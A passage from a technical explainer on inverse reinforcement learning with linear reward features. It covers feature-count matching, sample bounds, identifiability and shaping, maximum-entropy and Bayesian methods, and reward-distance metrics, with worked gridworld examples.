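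The geometry depends on the reward being a weighted sum. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) applies this geometry to people's preferences between pieces of behaviour, where each answer removes part of the space of weights. The paper notes that its method makes sense only for linear rewards. It also reports Ng and Russell's argument that linear rewards keep the computation feasible and are generally sufficient because the features themselves can be nonlinear. For example, "within two cells of mud" is a nonlinear function of position, but it can still have a single weight.

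### Finding the exact edges of the cone

The cone's dimension does not depend on the number of cells, but the number of expert samples needed to find its exact edges might. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that a learner that does not know the expert's policy needs more expert samples as the number of states grows, even if the reward is linear in known features and the learner can ask what the expert would do in any state. In the six-cell grid, a learner that has seen the best move everywhere except the top right still has a 45-degree cone, because the inequality that narrows it to 20 degrees comes from that cell. In a large grid, the cell that narrows the cone could be anywhere, which may be why the learner needs more samples.

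Lazzati and colleagues respond by measuring how far a candidate reward is from making the expert optimal, instead of checking whether it lies in the cone. This gap is the best value achievable under the candidate reward minus the expert's value under the same reward. In their example, a person likes a muffin slightly more than a cake and hates vegetable soup. A candidate reward that puts the cake just ahead of the muffin is outside the cone, but its gap is only 0.01, compared with 2 for a reward that favours the soup.

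The same happens just outside the 20-degree cone. If the candidate weights are −1 and −2.7, crossing the grey cell is worth −3.43 and going around is worth −3.439, so the demonstrator looks suboptimal by 0.009. Estimating this gap is much easier than finding the cone's exact edges. For rewards without features, Lazzati and colleagues' bound on the number of expert trajectories is proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. With linear rewards, the number of features replaces that product, so in a 128 by 128 grid with four actions and 64 features, 65,536 becomes 64.

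### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown that a learner can perform well without finding the cone. They wanted a policy that earns nearly as much reward as the expert under the true weights, even though the learner never discovers those weights.

Their argument takes one line. Let μ_E be the expert's feature counts and μ_L the learner's, and suppose the distance between them is at most ε. Then for any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1,

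|w·μ_L − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ_L − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because such weights have length at most 1. The bound holds for every set of weights in the class, including the true one. A learner that collects the same features as the expert in the same amounts will therefore earn the same reward, whatever the weights are.

The algorithm brings the counts together as follows:

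1. Start with any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

The result is a collection of policies. The designer can inspect them and pick one, or the agent can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities set so that its average feature counts are within ε of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is at most of order k/((1−γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1−γ)ε)). This bound, again, does not depend on the number of states.

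They also give a simpler version, the projection method, that replaces the optimisation in step 2 with a subtraction. It keeps a running blend of the counts found so far and subtracts this blend from the expert's counts to get the next weights. On the six-cell grid, this takes two rounds. The expert's counts from the top right are (3.439, 0). Suppose the learner's first policy crosses the grey cell, with counts (1, 0.9). Subtracting gives weights of (2.439, −0.9). White is now rewarding, so the best policy is to stay on white forever, with counts (10, 0).

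The learner's white count was too low and is now too high. The point closest to the expert on the line between the two policies is (3.504, 0.650), and subtracting it from the expert's counts gives weights of (−0.065, −0.650). Under these weights the best policy goes around the grey cell, as the expert does, and the algorithm stops.

Syed and Schapire point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that a learner that matches a far-from-optimal expert will also be far from optimal. They treat the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the feature weights that make the learner look worst compared with the expert. If the learner knows whether each feature is good or bad, it can sometimes beat the expert under every set of weights consistent with that knowledge. The number of rounds their algorithm needs also grows with log k instead of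 k log k.

### How many demonstrations are enough?

In practice the learner has to estimate the expert's counts by averaging over m demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng show that, to lose at most ε compared with the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ).

The number of states is absent from the formula because the learner estimates only k averages, whatever the size of the grid. Each feature is between 0 and 1, so each count, multiplied by 1 − γ, is also between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that the estimate of one scaled count is off by more than τ is at most 2 exp(−2τ²m). The chance that any of the k estimates is off by that much is therefore at most 2k exp(−2τ²m). Setting τ = (1−γ)ε/(2√k) keeps the combined error within ε/2, which leaves ε/2 for the algorithm's own error. Solving 2k exp(−2τ²m)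 ≤ δ for m gives the formula.

If the learner may lose 5% of the largest possible total reward, so that ε(1−γ) = 0.05, and δ is also 0.05, three features require about 11,500 demonstrations and 64 features require about 402,000, or 35 times as many. That increase is a factor of 21.3 from the k in front multiplied by a factor of 1.6 from the logarithm.

Syed and Schapire later removed the leading factor of k from the formula. Because the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the loss cannot exceed the largest error in any single count, so the errors do not have to be combined. With the new formula, going from 3 to 64 features multiplies the number of demonstrations by about 1.6. The formula also has a larger constant, so it requires more demonstrations than the old one when there are fewer than nine features. Syed and Schapire believe this part of their analysis also applies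 to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

Both formulas guarantee success in the worst case, and are a poor guide to how many demonstrations a learner needs in a typical grid.

### The 128 by 128 experiment

Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on grids with 16,384 cells. They divided each grid into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells, called macrocells, and gave each region its own feature. The agent could move in four directions, but each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending it in a random direction. The discount factor was 0.99, and the agent was equally likely to start in any cell.

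Each region's weight had a 90% chance of being zero and was otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Abbeel and Ng then rescaled the weights to add up to 1 and discarded any grid with fewer than two rewarded regions. On average, about six of the 64 regions carried a reward. The expert followed an optimal policy.

In the first test, the algorithm received the expert's exact feature counts. Over 40 runs, the original and projection versions approached those counts at similar speeds, though the projection version was slightly faster.

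In the second test, the algorithm had to estimate the counts from between 1 and 100,000 demonstrations. One version used all 64 features. Another knew in advance which regions carried a reward, though not how much, and used only those features. Abbeel and Ng compared them with three learners that copied the expert without inferring a reward:

| Learner | What it does |
|---|---|
| Mimic | Repeats the expert's action in cells where it has seen the expert, and acts at random elsewhere |
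| Stochastic region policy | Uses one set of action probabilities per region, equal to how often the expert took each action there |
| Majority region policy | Always takes the expert's most frequent action in the region |

The algorithm approached the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying learners needed. It needed even fewer when it was given the regions that mattered, as the theory would suggest. The mimic was slow because it could copy the expert's action in a cell only after seeing the expert there. The region policies did better than the mimic at first but never reached the expert's level. The expert may need to go up in one part of a region and right in another to reach a reward, and a policy with a single rule for the whole region can't do both.

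The region policies used the same 64 regions as the algorithm, so their failure shows that what the features describe matters. In this grid, 64 numbers are enough to describe the reward exactly, but not the optimal policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) reach a similar conclusion from theory in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inferring a reward is preferable when the reward has a short description and the policy is hard to describe directly, but copying can be better when the policy is the one with the short description.

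The comparison favoured the algorithm in two ways. It was given the transition probabilities, which the copying learners did not use, and could plan with them. Abbeel and Ng also scored it by the best policy in its collection, and identifying that policy requires the true reward. Outside an experiment, a designer would have to choose a policy by inspection or use the random mixture.

### Good behaviour with the wrong weights

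Abbeel and Ng warn that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". Its guarantee depends only on matching the feature counts. The two rounds on the six-cell grid ended with perfect behaviour, but the learned weights of −0.065 for white and −0.650 for grey make grey 10 times as bad as white, while the true weights make it only 4 times as bad.

The error has no effect until the grid changes. Suppose the detour has 10 white cells instead of 3. Under the true weights, crossing the grey cell is worth −4.6 and going around is worth −6.86, so the agent should cross. An agent with the learned weights still goes around, and its regret is 2.26. It would take a detour of any length, because with γ = 0.9 the total penalty for even an endless walk over white cells is no more than 10 times the penalty for one.

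A driving simulation in the same paper gave a similar result. One author drove in the middle lane for two minutes and ignored all other cars. The learned policy also spent all its time in the middle lane. Its weights were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right lane, although nothing in this driving style favours left over right. Abbeel and Ng had no true reward to compare with these weights. They report that the weights generally make intuitive sense, but that their theory guarantees nothing about them.

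More demonstrations from a perfect expert would not correct the ratio of 10 in the six-cell grid, because the expert goes down from the top right whether grey is 4 or 10 times as bad as white. A learner can tell these ratios apart if it sees enough choices from a noisily rational demonstrator. With β = 1 and w_white = −1, such a demonstrator crosses the grey cell 13% of the time if w_grey is −4, but only 0.07% of the time if w_grey is −10.

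Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, for a close relative of this demonstrator, the squared error in the weights shrinks roughly in proportion to k/n, where k is the number of features and n the number of demonstrations. Four times as many demonstrations therefore halve the error. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate when moves are deterministic. Their error measure gives more weight to errors that affect behaviour more. The result requires every change in the reward weights to have some effect on behaviour, which fails if, for example, mud and cliff cells always coincide.

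## What stays undetermined when the features are right?

Different weights can produce the same behaviour, and more demonstrations remove only some of this ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two kinds in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Representational ambiguity is present in every environment. Doubling a reward, for example, only changes its units. Experimental ambiguity depends on the environment, so demonstrations in a different environment might resolve it.

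| Source of ambiguity | Why behaviour stays the same | What a small set of features does |
|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | Every policy is optimal | Nothing, but fixing the length of the weights excludes it |
| Positive rescaling | All values change by the same factor | Nothing, so the experimenter has to fix the scale |
| Potential-based shaping | All routes from a cell gain the same amount | Removes it, unless the shaping term is a weighted sum of the features |
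| A feature out of reach | No choice depends on it | Helps if the same feature also occurs within reach |
| A feature that all routes collect equally | It cancels out of every comparison | Nothing, if the feature has its own weight |

The way the experimenter fixes the scale affects whether rewards that make every policy optimal are excluded. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* requires the rewards to add up to 1, which excludes the zero reward but still allows a reward that is equal everywhere. In the 8 by 8 grid with mud and a cliff, all the goal's features are 0, so the only reward that is equal everywhere is zero, and fixing the length of the weights excludes it.

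When the demonstrator avoids a feature, the learner can infer something about its weight only if the demonstrator could have reached it. The demonstrator's detour puts an upper limit on the cliff weight, but if a wall closed off the bottom row, the learner would find out nothing about that weight.

### Shaping

Suppose the experimenter picks any number Ψ(s) for each cell, called its potential, and adds γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. If the terminal cell has potential 0, the additions along a route cancel in pairs:

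[γΨ(s₁) − Ψ(s₀)] + γ[γΨ(s₂) − Ψ(s₁)] + … = −Ψ(s₀).

Every route from the same cell gains the same amount, so the best route doesn't change. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policies. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, may alter them unless more is known about the environment.

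Shaping makes a full table of rewards impossible to recover from one policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a variant of the noisily rational demonstrator that also gets a bonus for keeping its choices random. They show that the rewards consistent with its policy π are exactly

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

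where V can be any function of the cell. In an endless 5 by 5 grid with four actions, there are 100 rewards to find, one for each cell and action. The policy supplies only 75 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each cell add up to 1. The remaining 25 are the values V, which the learner is free to choose.

Using only a few features rules out most of these alternatives. In the six-cell grid, the reward depends only on the colour of the current cell, so a shaping term would have to be the same for every move out of a cell. All the cells reachable in one move from a given cell would then need the same potential. The agent can stay put in any non-terminal cell by bumping into a wall, so each of these cells must have the same potential as its neighbours, which makes all the potentials equal. The terminal cell's potential is 0, so they are all 0 and no shaping is possible.

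This argument depends on the agent staying in place when it bumps into a wall. If it had to change cells at every step, it would alternate between black and white squares, as if on a chessboard. In an endless grid, the experimenter could then add c to the reward of every black square and subtract c/γ from that of every white square without affecting behaviour, as a proof by Cao and colleagues implies. A learner with a reward table could not detect this change, but one that used only mud and cliff features could not represent it.

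A badly chosen feature can still introduce shaping. A designer might reward progress towards the goal in the 8 by 8 grid with the feature d(s) − γd(s′), where d is the number of moves from a cell to the goal. This is a shaping term with potential −d. Its discounted sum is 7 on every route from S to the goal, whether the route goes through the mud, along the cliff or over the top, so no demonstration can reveal its weight. Leaving γ out of the feature solves the problem. The discounted sum of d(s) − d(s′) is 6.03 through the mud but 2.59 on a route that first goes straight up from S and then over the top, so the feature's weight can affect the choice of route.

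### The step cost

A feature that equals 1 everywhere has a discounted sum of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ) along every endless route. Changing its weight therefore changes the value of all these routes equally, so the weight can't be inferred from demonstrations.

This can happen even if no single feature is constant. Suppose the terminal cell of the six-cell grid becomes an ordinary white cell and the run never ends. Every cell is now either white or grey, so with γ = 0.9 the two discounted counts of any route add up to 10. Its value is

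w_white(10 − μ_grey) + w_grey μ_grey = 10 w_white + (w_grey − w_white) μ_grey.

The first term is the same for every route, so only the difference between the weights matters. The true weights of −1 and −4 produce the same behaviour as 0 and −3, or even 5 and 2.

Restoring the terminal cell makes the routes differ in length. With weights of −1 and −4, the agent heads for the terminal cell, but with 5 and 2 it stays on white forever. Similarly, in the 8 by 8 grid, the step feature adds up to 6.03 through the mud, 7.40 along the cliff and 11.64 over the top, so the step weight affects which route is best. If the agent stayed at the goal forever and the feature also counted there, all three totals would be 20.

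Adding a constant to the reward can change the optimal policy in these grids because the reward stops at the terminal cell, so longer routes collect the constant more times. Amin and Singh prove that adding a constant never changes the optimal policy, but in their model no run ends, so an agent that stays at the goal forever still receives the constant at every step. The constant also leaves the optimal policy unchanged when runs have a fixed number of steps, because every route then has the same length.

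### The rank test

A single test covers all the ambiguity that comes from the environment. For each cell s and pair of actions a and b, the test uses the difference in discounted feature counts, μ(s, a) − μ(s, b), where the agent acts optimally after the first action. These differences form the rows of a matrix D with one column per feature. Changing the weights by δ leaves every difference in value unchanged exactly when Dδ = 0. If the rank of D (the number of linearly independent rows) equals the number of features, the only such δ is zero.

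Independent raw features do not guarantee that the data can determine the weights. In the endless version of the six-cell grid, a white cell has features (1, 0) and the grey cell has (0, 1), so the raw features have rank 2. But the two counts always add to 10, so any difference in counts is a multiple of (1, −1) and D has rank 1. The weights are therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind cannot determine them.

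Comparing only the immediate features of each action gives the opposite error, because it wrongly suggests that nothing can be learned. The agent collects the features of its current cell whichever way it moves, so all the immediate differences are zero. But in the original six-cell grid, the choice at the top right gives D the rows (2.439, −0.9) for the detour against the grey cell and (−0.656, 0) for the detour against a wall bump. These rows are independent, so D has rank 2.

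Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an equivalent condition for their closely related demonstrator. Two weight vectors produce the same distribution of routes exactly when their difference, multiplied by the matrix that measures how the best achievable value curves as the weights change, gives zero. If a change in the weights doesn't change the feature counts, the value changes linearly, so there is no curvature.

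Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, developed tests of this type for runs with a fixed number of steps. The tests first find all the changes to a reward table that leave the policy unchanged, then keep only those that are weighted sums of the features. In one 5 by 5 grid, a wall forces an agent that starts at the bottom left to climb the left column before it can turn. All its routes share this climb, so if the reward is a table, the rewards in that column can change without affecting the policy.

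They then described the reward with two features, the negative distances to a burger joint and a vehicle charging station. This removed the ambiguity in the column, because changing either weight also changes the rewards elsewhere. They could recover the reward exactly for three of the four placements of these landmarks they tried, and only up to a constant for the fourth. The two distances can combine into a constant only if the landmarks are in opposite corners, in which case every cell's distances to them add up to 8.

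The rank test assumes that the learner knows the policy exactly. When the policy is estimated from demonstrations, a matrix that barely passes the test can still give poor weights, because errors grow when the rows are almost dependent. For example, if mud and cliff coincided in all but one rarely visited cell, the learner would have to separate their weights using the few choices that depend on that cell. Cao and colleagues give a similar warning about their own equations.

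### From inequalities to equations

Full rank doesn't mean that an optimal demonstrator reveals the exact weights. Its choices give only inequalities, which usually leave a cone of consistent weights. A noisily rational demonstrator also reveals how much better one action is than another, through how often it takes the worse one. Dividing its probabilities for two actions and taking the logarithm gives an equation:

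log [P(a | s) / P(b | s)] = β w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)).

A learner that knows the probabilities and β can solve for w. The most frequent action in each cell is the best one, so the learner also knows the optimal policy and can compute the counts. With β = 1, comparing how often the demonstrator goes down from the top right of the six-cell grid (42.5%) with how often it crosses the grey cell (13.3%) or bumps into a given wall (22.1%) gives

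2.439 w_white − 0.9 w_grey = 1.161

−0.656 w_white = 0.656.

The second equation gives w_white = −1, and the first then gives w_grey = −4. These are the true weights, including their scale. The equations also exclude the zero reward, under which all four moves would be equally likely. Recovering the scale requires knowing β, though. A learner that wrongly assumed β = 2 would get w_white = −0.5 and w_grey = −2.

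The equations become harder to use as the demonstrator gets better. With β = 5, the demonstrator crosses the grey cell only about once in 360 visits to the top right, so the learner needs many demonstrations to estimate the probability of crossing. A perfect demonstrator never crosses it, so the learner has only the inequality to use.

Noise alone does not make a full reward table identifiable, because the values V in the formula from Cao and colleagues are still undetermined. Cao and colleagues show that a second demonstrator with the same reward can fix these values up to a constant if it has a different discount factor or acts in an environment with different transitions. In a 5 by 5 grid with four actions, the two policies give 100 equations in 50 unknown values, 25 for each demonstrator. The environments must differ enough for the equations to separate immediate rewards from the value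 of later ones. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this condition in terms of shaping. The reward stays ambiguous if a shaping term in one environment equals a shaping term in the other.

### The fewest features

If the learner does not know the features, it can look for the consistent reward that needs the fewest. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* does this for rewards that change over time. In its 5 by 5 grid, the reward depends on two features, a home cell and a water cell, whose weights drift over 50 steps. The method writes the reward table for each step as one column of a matrix. The rank of the matrix is the number of features needed to describe all 50 tables.

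Minimising the rank directly is hard, so the method instead minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values. This standard substitute makes the problem convex, so computers can solve it efficiently. The method recovered the home and water features, but only after the researchers aligned its answer with the true features. Any two independent mixtures of home and water describe the same rewards equally well, so the data cannot determine which pair is the true one.

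The learned reward also worked in new environments, including a version of the grid with added barriers. The score there was the average log-likelihood that each learned policy assigned to the true agent's moves (higher is better). The learned reward scored −1.252, nearly matching the true reward's −1.250. A standard method that knew the true features but assumed a fixed reward scored −1.324.

The preference for few features helps here because the weights change. If the reward were the same at every step, all the columns would be identical and the rank would be at most 1. A single feature, the reward itself, would be enough, so the preference would not help choose between fixed rewards.

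Such equations can require a lot of data. The paper's other method, which looks for the reward that changes least often, found all five changes in the reward when given exact policies. It found only about one with 200,000 demonstrations and needed 8 million to find all five reliably. These experiments had a separate reward for every cell and action, so a learner with a few known features should need far fewer demonstrations.

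### One layout may not be enough

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one layout can leave the weights ambiguous. This happens when two routes in a second layout differ in their feature counts in a way that no linear combination of the differences between routes in the first layout can produce. Some change u in the weights then affects a comparison between routes in the second layout but none in the first. The true weights plus any multiple of u fit all possible feedback from the first layout, including a complete ranking of its routes, but a large enough multiple reverses a preference in the second.

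In the 8 by 8 grid with mud only along the bottom row, for example, only the sum of the mud and cliff weights affects behaviour. An agent that learned weights of −1 and −4 there, instead of −3 and −2, would walk through the mud in the original layout, with a regret of 1.73.

Larian and colleagues use two small grids of white and grey cells to show the role of layout. The grids have the same true weights but different cell arrangements and terminal positions. Optimal demonstrations in the first grid are consistent with a smaller set of weights, which lies entirely inside the set for the second. A reward learned in the first grid therefore works in both, but one learned in the second may fail in the first.

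Moving the grey cell of the six-cell grid to the top right corner has the same effect. From the bottom right, the demonstrator can now avoid grey without taking a longer route. Its complete policy implies only that w_grey ≤ w_white ≤ 0. The weights that satisfy this form a wedge of 45 degrees, compared with 20 degrees in the original grid. A learner could therefore choose equal weights, and it would again lose 1.161 when starting from the top right of the original grid.

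This ambiguity is milder than the one in the theorem. In such grids an agent can spend extra time on either colour, so the differences in counts cover both directions and the theorem's condition does not hold. The wedge is wider because optimal choices give only inequalities. A noisily rational demonstrator with a known β would reveal both weights in either version of the six-cell grid, but in the mud example no demonstrator could separate the two weights without a new layout.

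Larian and colleagues also computed the consistent sets for 200 random 2 by 3 layouts with between one and five grey cells. Some sets were thin wedges and others were much wider, typically those for layouts with more grey cells. Their teaching algorithm therefore chooses layouts before it chooses feedback.

### Choosing the environment

Amin and Singh earlier proposed that the learner should choose where to watch the demonstrator. In their maze example, the agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. The reward may all be at x, or there may also be a smaller reward at a square y on the way. The learner can tell these cases apart by moving the walls. If the agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, the learner finds out that y has a reward and roughly how large it is compared with the reward at x.

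A learner that can create any transitions needs few experiments if each one reveals the complete optimal policy in one environment. It first finds the best and worst cells by pairing up the candidates and letting the agent choose between staying in its cell and switching to the other. Each experiment halves the number of candidates. The learner then offers the agent a choice between staying in a given cell and a gamble between the best and worst cells. It adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, which shows where that cell's reward lies between the two extremes. The learner can test all cells at once, so a grid of 64 cells takes 6 experiments to find the best cell, 6 to find the worst and 7 to place the others to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

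An experimenter can rarely teleport an agent between cells, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only add or remove walls. Their greedy algorithm chooses the maze guaranteed to eliminate the largest part of the set of rewards consistent with the agent's behavior so far, records the agent's behavior in that maze, and repeats. They tested it on a 10 by 10 grid with one cell worth 10, five cells worth 1 and the rest worth 0. Without repeated experiments, even the best of 1,300 combinations of maze and settings had an average error of more than 5 in its worst cell, which is too large to tell the main reward from the small ones.

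Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, let the learner change the environment while it works with the demonstrator. They prove that for any reward there is an environment in which the optimal policy determines the reward up to scale and an added constant. But the right environment depends on the reward, which the learner does not know, so the theorem is more useful for checking a guess. The learner can build the environment for a candidate reward and see in one episode whether the demonstrator acts as predicted.

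In the Maze-Maker experiment, a learner and an expert move a cart around a 7 by 7 grid to collect three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3, whose locations only the expert knows. The learner can unlock two of the doors around the cart at each step, so its policy determines the maze in which the expert acts. In one test the expert was noisily rational, with β = 10. More demonstrations in the same maze improved the learner's estimate of the rewards, but demonstrations in new mazes improved it much more.

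Both experiments were difficult cases because the learner had to find a separate reward for each state. In a grid with two or three features, one well-chosen layout can pass the rank test, and another layout helps only if it adds a missing direction or narrows the cone.

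## How do learning algorithms estimate the weights, and how is success scored?

Real demonstrations rarely satisfy the inequalities. If a demonstrator in the six-cell grid goes around the grey cell once and across it once, both choices are optimal only if grey is exactly 2.71 times as bad as white. If the demonstrator also bumps into a wall, all three choices are optimal only if the reward is zero everywhere. Learning algorithms therefore calculate how probable the demonstrations are under a given set of weights. Maximum-entropy IRL searches for the single set that makes them most probable, and Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to every set.

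### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began with Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching the demonstrator's feature counts. Many different mixtures of routes can match the counts of an imperfect demonstrator. Ziebart and colleagues choose the mixture with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the counts allow. If moves are deterministic, the probability of a route with feature counts f is

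P(route) = exp(w·f) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(w·f) over all routes. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and a route becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises.

The log-probability of a demonstrated route is w·f − log Z. Its slope with respect to the weights is f minus the average counts that the model predicts. The learner therefore raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrator collects more often than the model predicts, and lowers the weight of any feature that the demonstrator collects less often. The algorithm has five steps:

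1. Average the feature counts of the demonstrations, and start with any weights.
2. Work backwards from the end of the run to find the total of exp(reward) over all routes from each cell. This resembles value iteration, with a sum in place of the maximum. Each action's share of the total is its probability.
3. Work forwards from the starting cell to find how often the model expects the agent to visit each cell, and convert the visits into expected feature counts.
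4. Change each weight by a step size times the gap between its demonstrated and expected counts.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the gaps are close to zero.

The two passes save the computer from listing every route, which would be impossible in a large grid.

In the six-cell grid, suppose the learner is given the white weight of −1 and considers only the two routes from the top right. This example keeps γ = 0.9, although Ziebart and colleagues do not discount. A noisily rational demonstrator with a grey weight of −4 and β = 1 takes the detour 76% of the time, so its average grey count is 0.215. The learner starts with a grey weight of −1, which predicts that the demonstrator will cross 82% of the time, for a grey count of 0.741. The demonstrator's count minus the predicted count is −0.526, so a step size of 1 lowers the weight to −1.526. After five steps the weight is −2.91, which is low enough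 to make the detour the better route, and after 20 steps it is −3.92. It converges to −4, where the counts match.

A perfect demonstrator never crosses the grey cell, so its grey count is zero. The model's expected count is always slightly above zero, so the estimated weight for grey keeps falling forever. The usual remedy is to penalize large weights, and Ziebart and colleagues point out that allowing for error in the measured counts has the same effect.

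Slips make the exact distribution too hard to compute, so Ziebart and colleagues assume that randomness in the moves has little effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, drops this assumption. The imitation library's Cliffworld tutorial uses this version and reports the largest gap between the learner's and the expert's expected visits to any state over a 40-step run. With a neural network, this gap fell to 0.05 visits when the learner received the expert's exact visit frequencies, but only to 0.51 when it had to estimate them from ten demonstrations.

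### Noise in routes and noise in moves

The formula for P(route) models noise differently from the noisily rational demonstrator, who chooses one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths, two of which share their first step. Their model gives each path a probability of one third. A demonstrator who chooses step by step takes the separate path half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. The step-by-step probabilities change on the return journey because the paths branch differently, even though the rewards are the same.

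In the route model, the 126 equally good routes over the top of the 8 by 8 grid are together 126 times as likely as a single route with the same reward. A learner that assumes one model when the demonstrator follows the other may mistake this effect of the number of routes for a preference.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with 22 features such as road type and left turns. The most likely route under their model shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 77.3% for the step-by-step model and 75.3% for a maximum-margin method. The differences are small and concern only route prediction, since nobody knew the drivers' true weights.

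### Bayesian IRL

A single best estimate hides how many other weights would fit almost as well. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead start with a prior probability for each reward and update it with Bayes' theorem:

P(w | demonstrations) ∝ P(w) × Π P(a | s, w).

The product runs over the demonstrated moves, and P(a | s, w) is the probability that a noisily rational demonstrator with weights w takes action a in cell s. The result is the posterior, the learner's belief after seeing the demonstrations.

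Suppose a learner in the six-cell grid assigns equal probability to two possible weight vectors, (−1, −1) and (−1, −4). It is given β = 1, considers only the two routes from the top right, and observes the demonstrator taking the detour.

| | Weights (−1, −1) | Weights (−1, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the detour | −3.439 | −3.439 |
| Value of crossing grey | −1.9 | −4.6 |
| Probability of the detour | 0.18 | 0.76 |
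| Prior | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prior × probability | 0.088 | 0.381 |
| Posterior | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The posteriors are the products divided by their sum, 0.469. A second detour would raise the probability of (−1, −4) from 81% to 95%, and a crossing would instead lower it to 56%. A learner that considered all four actions at every step of the first detour would already assign it 90%, because the demonstrator passed up further chances to cross grey.

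With two or three weights, a computer can do the same calculation on a fine mesh. If each weight runs from −5 to 0 in steps of 0.1, two weights have 2,601 combinations and three have 132,651, and the computer has to solve the grid once for each combination. With 64 weights, there would be about 10¹⁰⁹ combinations.

For larger problems, Ramachandran and Amir sample from the posterior with PolicyWalk, an algorithm that takes a random walk over possible rewards. At each step it proposes a neighbouring reward. It always accepts a reward with a higher posterior probability than the current one, and accepts a less probable reward with a chance equal to its probability divided by the current one's. In the long run it visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. To save time, it keeps the current optimal policy and recomputes it only when the new reward makes some other action better.

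The learner still has to choose one policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward is the best choice on average over the posterior, because the value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value is its value under the average reward. At even odds, the mean grey weight in the example is −2.5, and the learner should cross. After one detour, the mean is −3.43, and the learner should go around, with an expected loss of 0.29 compared with 0.94 for crossing.

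The prior matters most when there are few demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir show that, given a complete optimal policy and a particular prior that favours rewards near zero, the most probable reward is the one Ng and Russell's linear program returns. They prefer the posterior mean to the most probable reward because the posterior often has several separate peaks.

Tests of the Bayesian method used random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states and two simulated experts. Neither expert followed the method's assumed noise formula. One had stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method still recovered more accurate rewards and better policies than Ng and Russell's algorithm, so it can tolerate at least some mismatch between the demonstrator and the assumed noise.

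### Ways to score the answer

Ramachandran and Amir scored the reward and the policy separately, because an estimate can score well on one and badly on the other. In the two cases below, the white weight is −1 throughout. In one case, the true grey weight is −4 and the learner estimates −10. In the other, the true grey weight is −2.8 and the learner estimates −2.6.

| Score | True −4, learned −10 | True −2.8, learned −2.6 |
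|---|---|---|
| Distance between the weight vectors | 6 | 0.2 |
| Angle between the weight vectors | 8.3° | 1.4° |
| Regret from the top right | 0 | 0.081 |
| Expected value difference | 0 | 0.016 |
| Divergence between predicted behaviours | 1.02 | 0.004 |
| EPIC distance | 0.095 | 0.021 |
| STARC distance | 0.16 | 0.015 |

The large error loses no reward because the agent goes around the grey cell either way. The small error crosses the 2.71 threshold and changes the route. The large error still scores worse on every measure except regret and expected value difference.

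Expected value difference is the regret averaged over starting cells, here the five non-terminal cells with equal probability. The divergence measures how badly the learned weights predict a noisily rational demonstrator. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average difference between the log-probabilities that the true and learned models assign to the two routes, with β = 1. The true demonstrator crosses grey 24% of the time, but a model with a learned weight of −10 predicts a crossing only once in about 700 runs.

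*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out a more basic defect in using plain distance to compare rewards. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it far from the original without changing the best behaviour, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. The angle between rewards avoids both problems, but it doesn't account for shaping or the layout of the grid.

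EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes shaping from both rewards, puts them on the same scale and measures how strongly they correlate. In the six-cell grid, where the reward depends only on the cell, the EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards across the cells. EPIC does not use the transition probabilities, so two grids with the same cells but different walls give the same distance.

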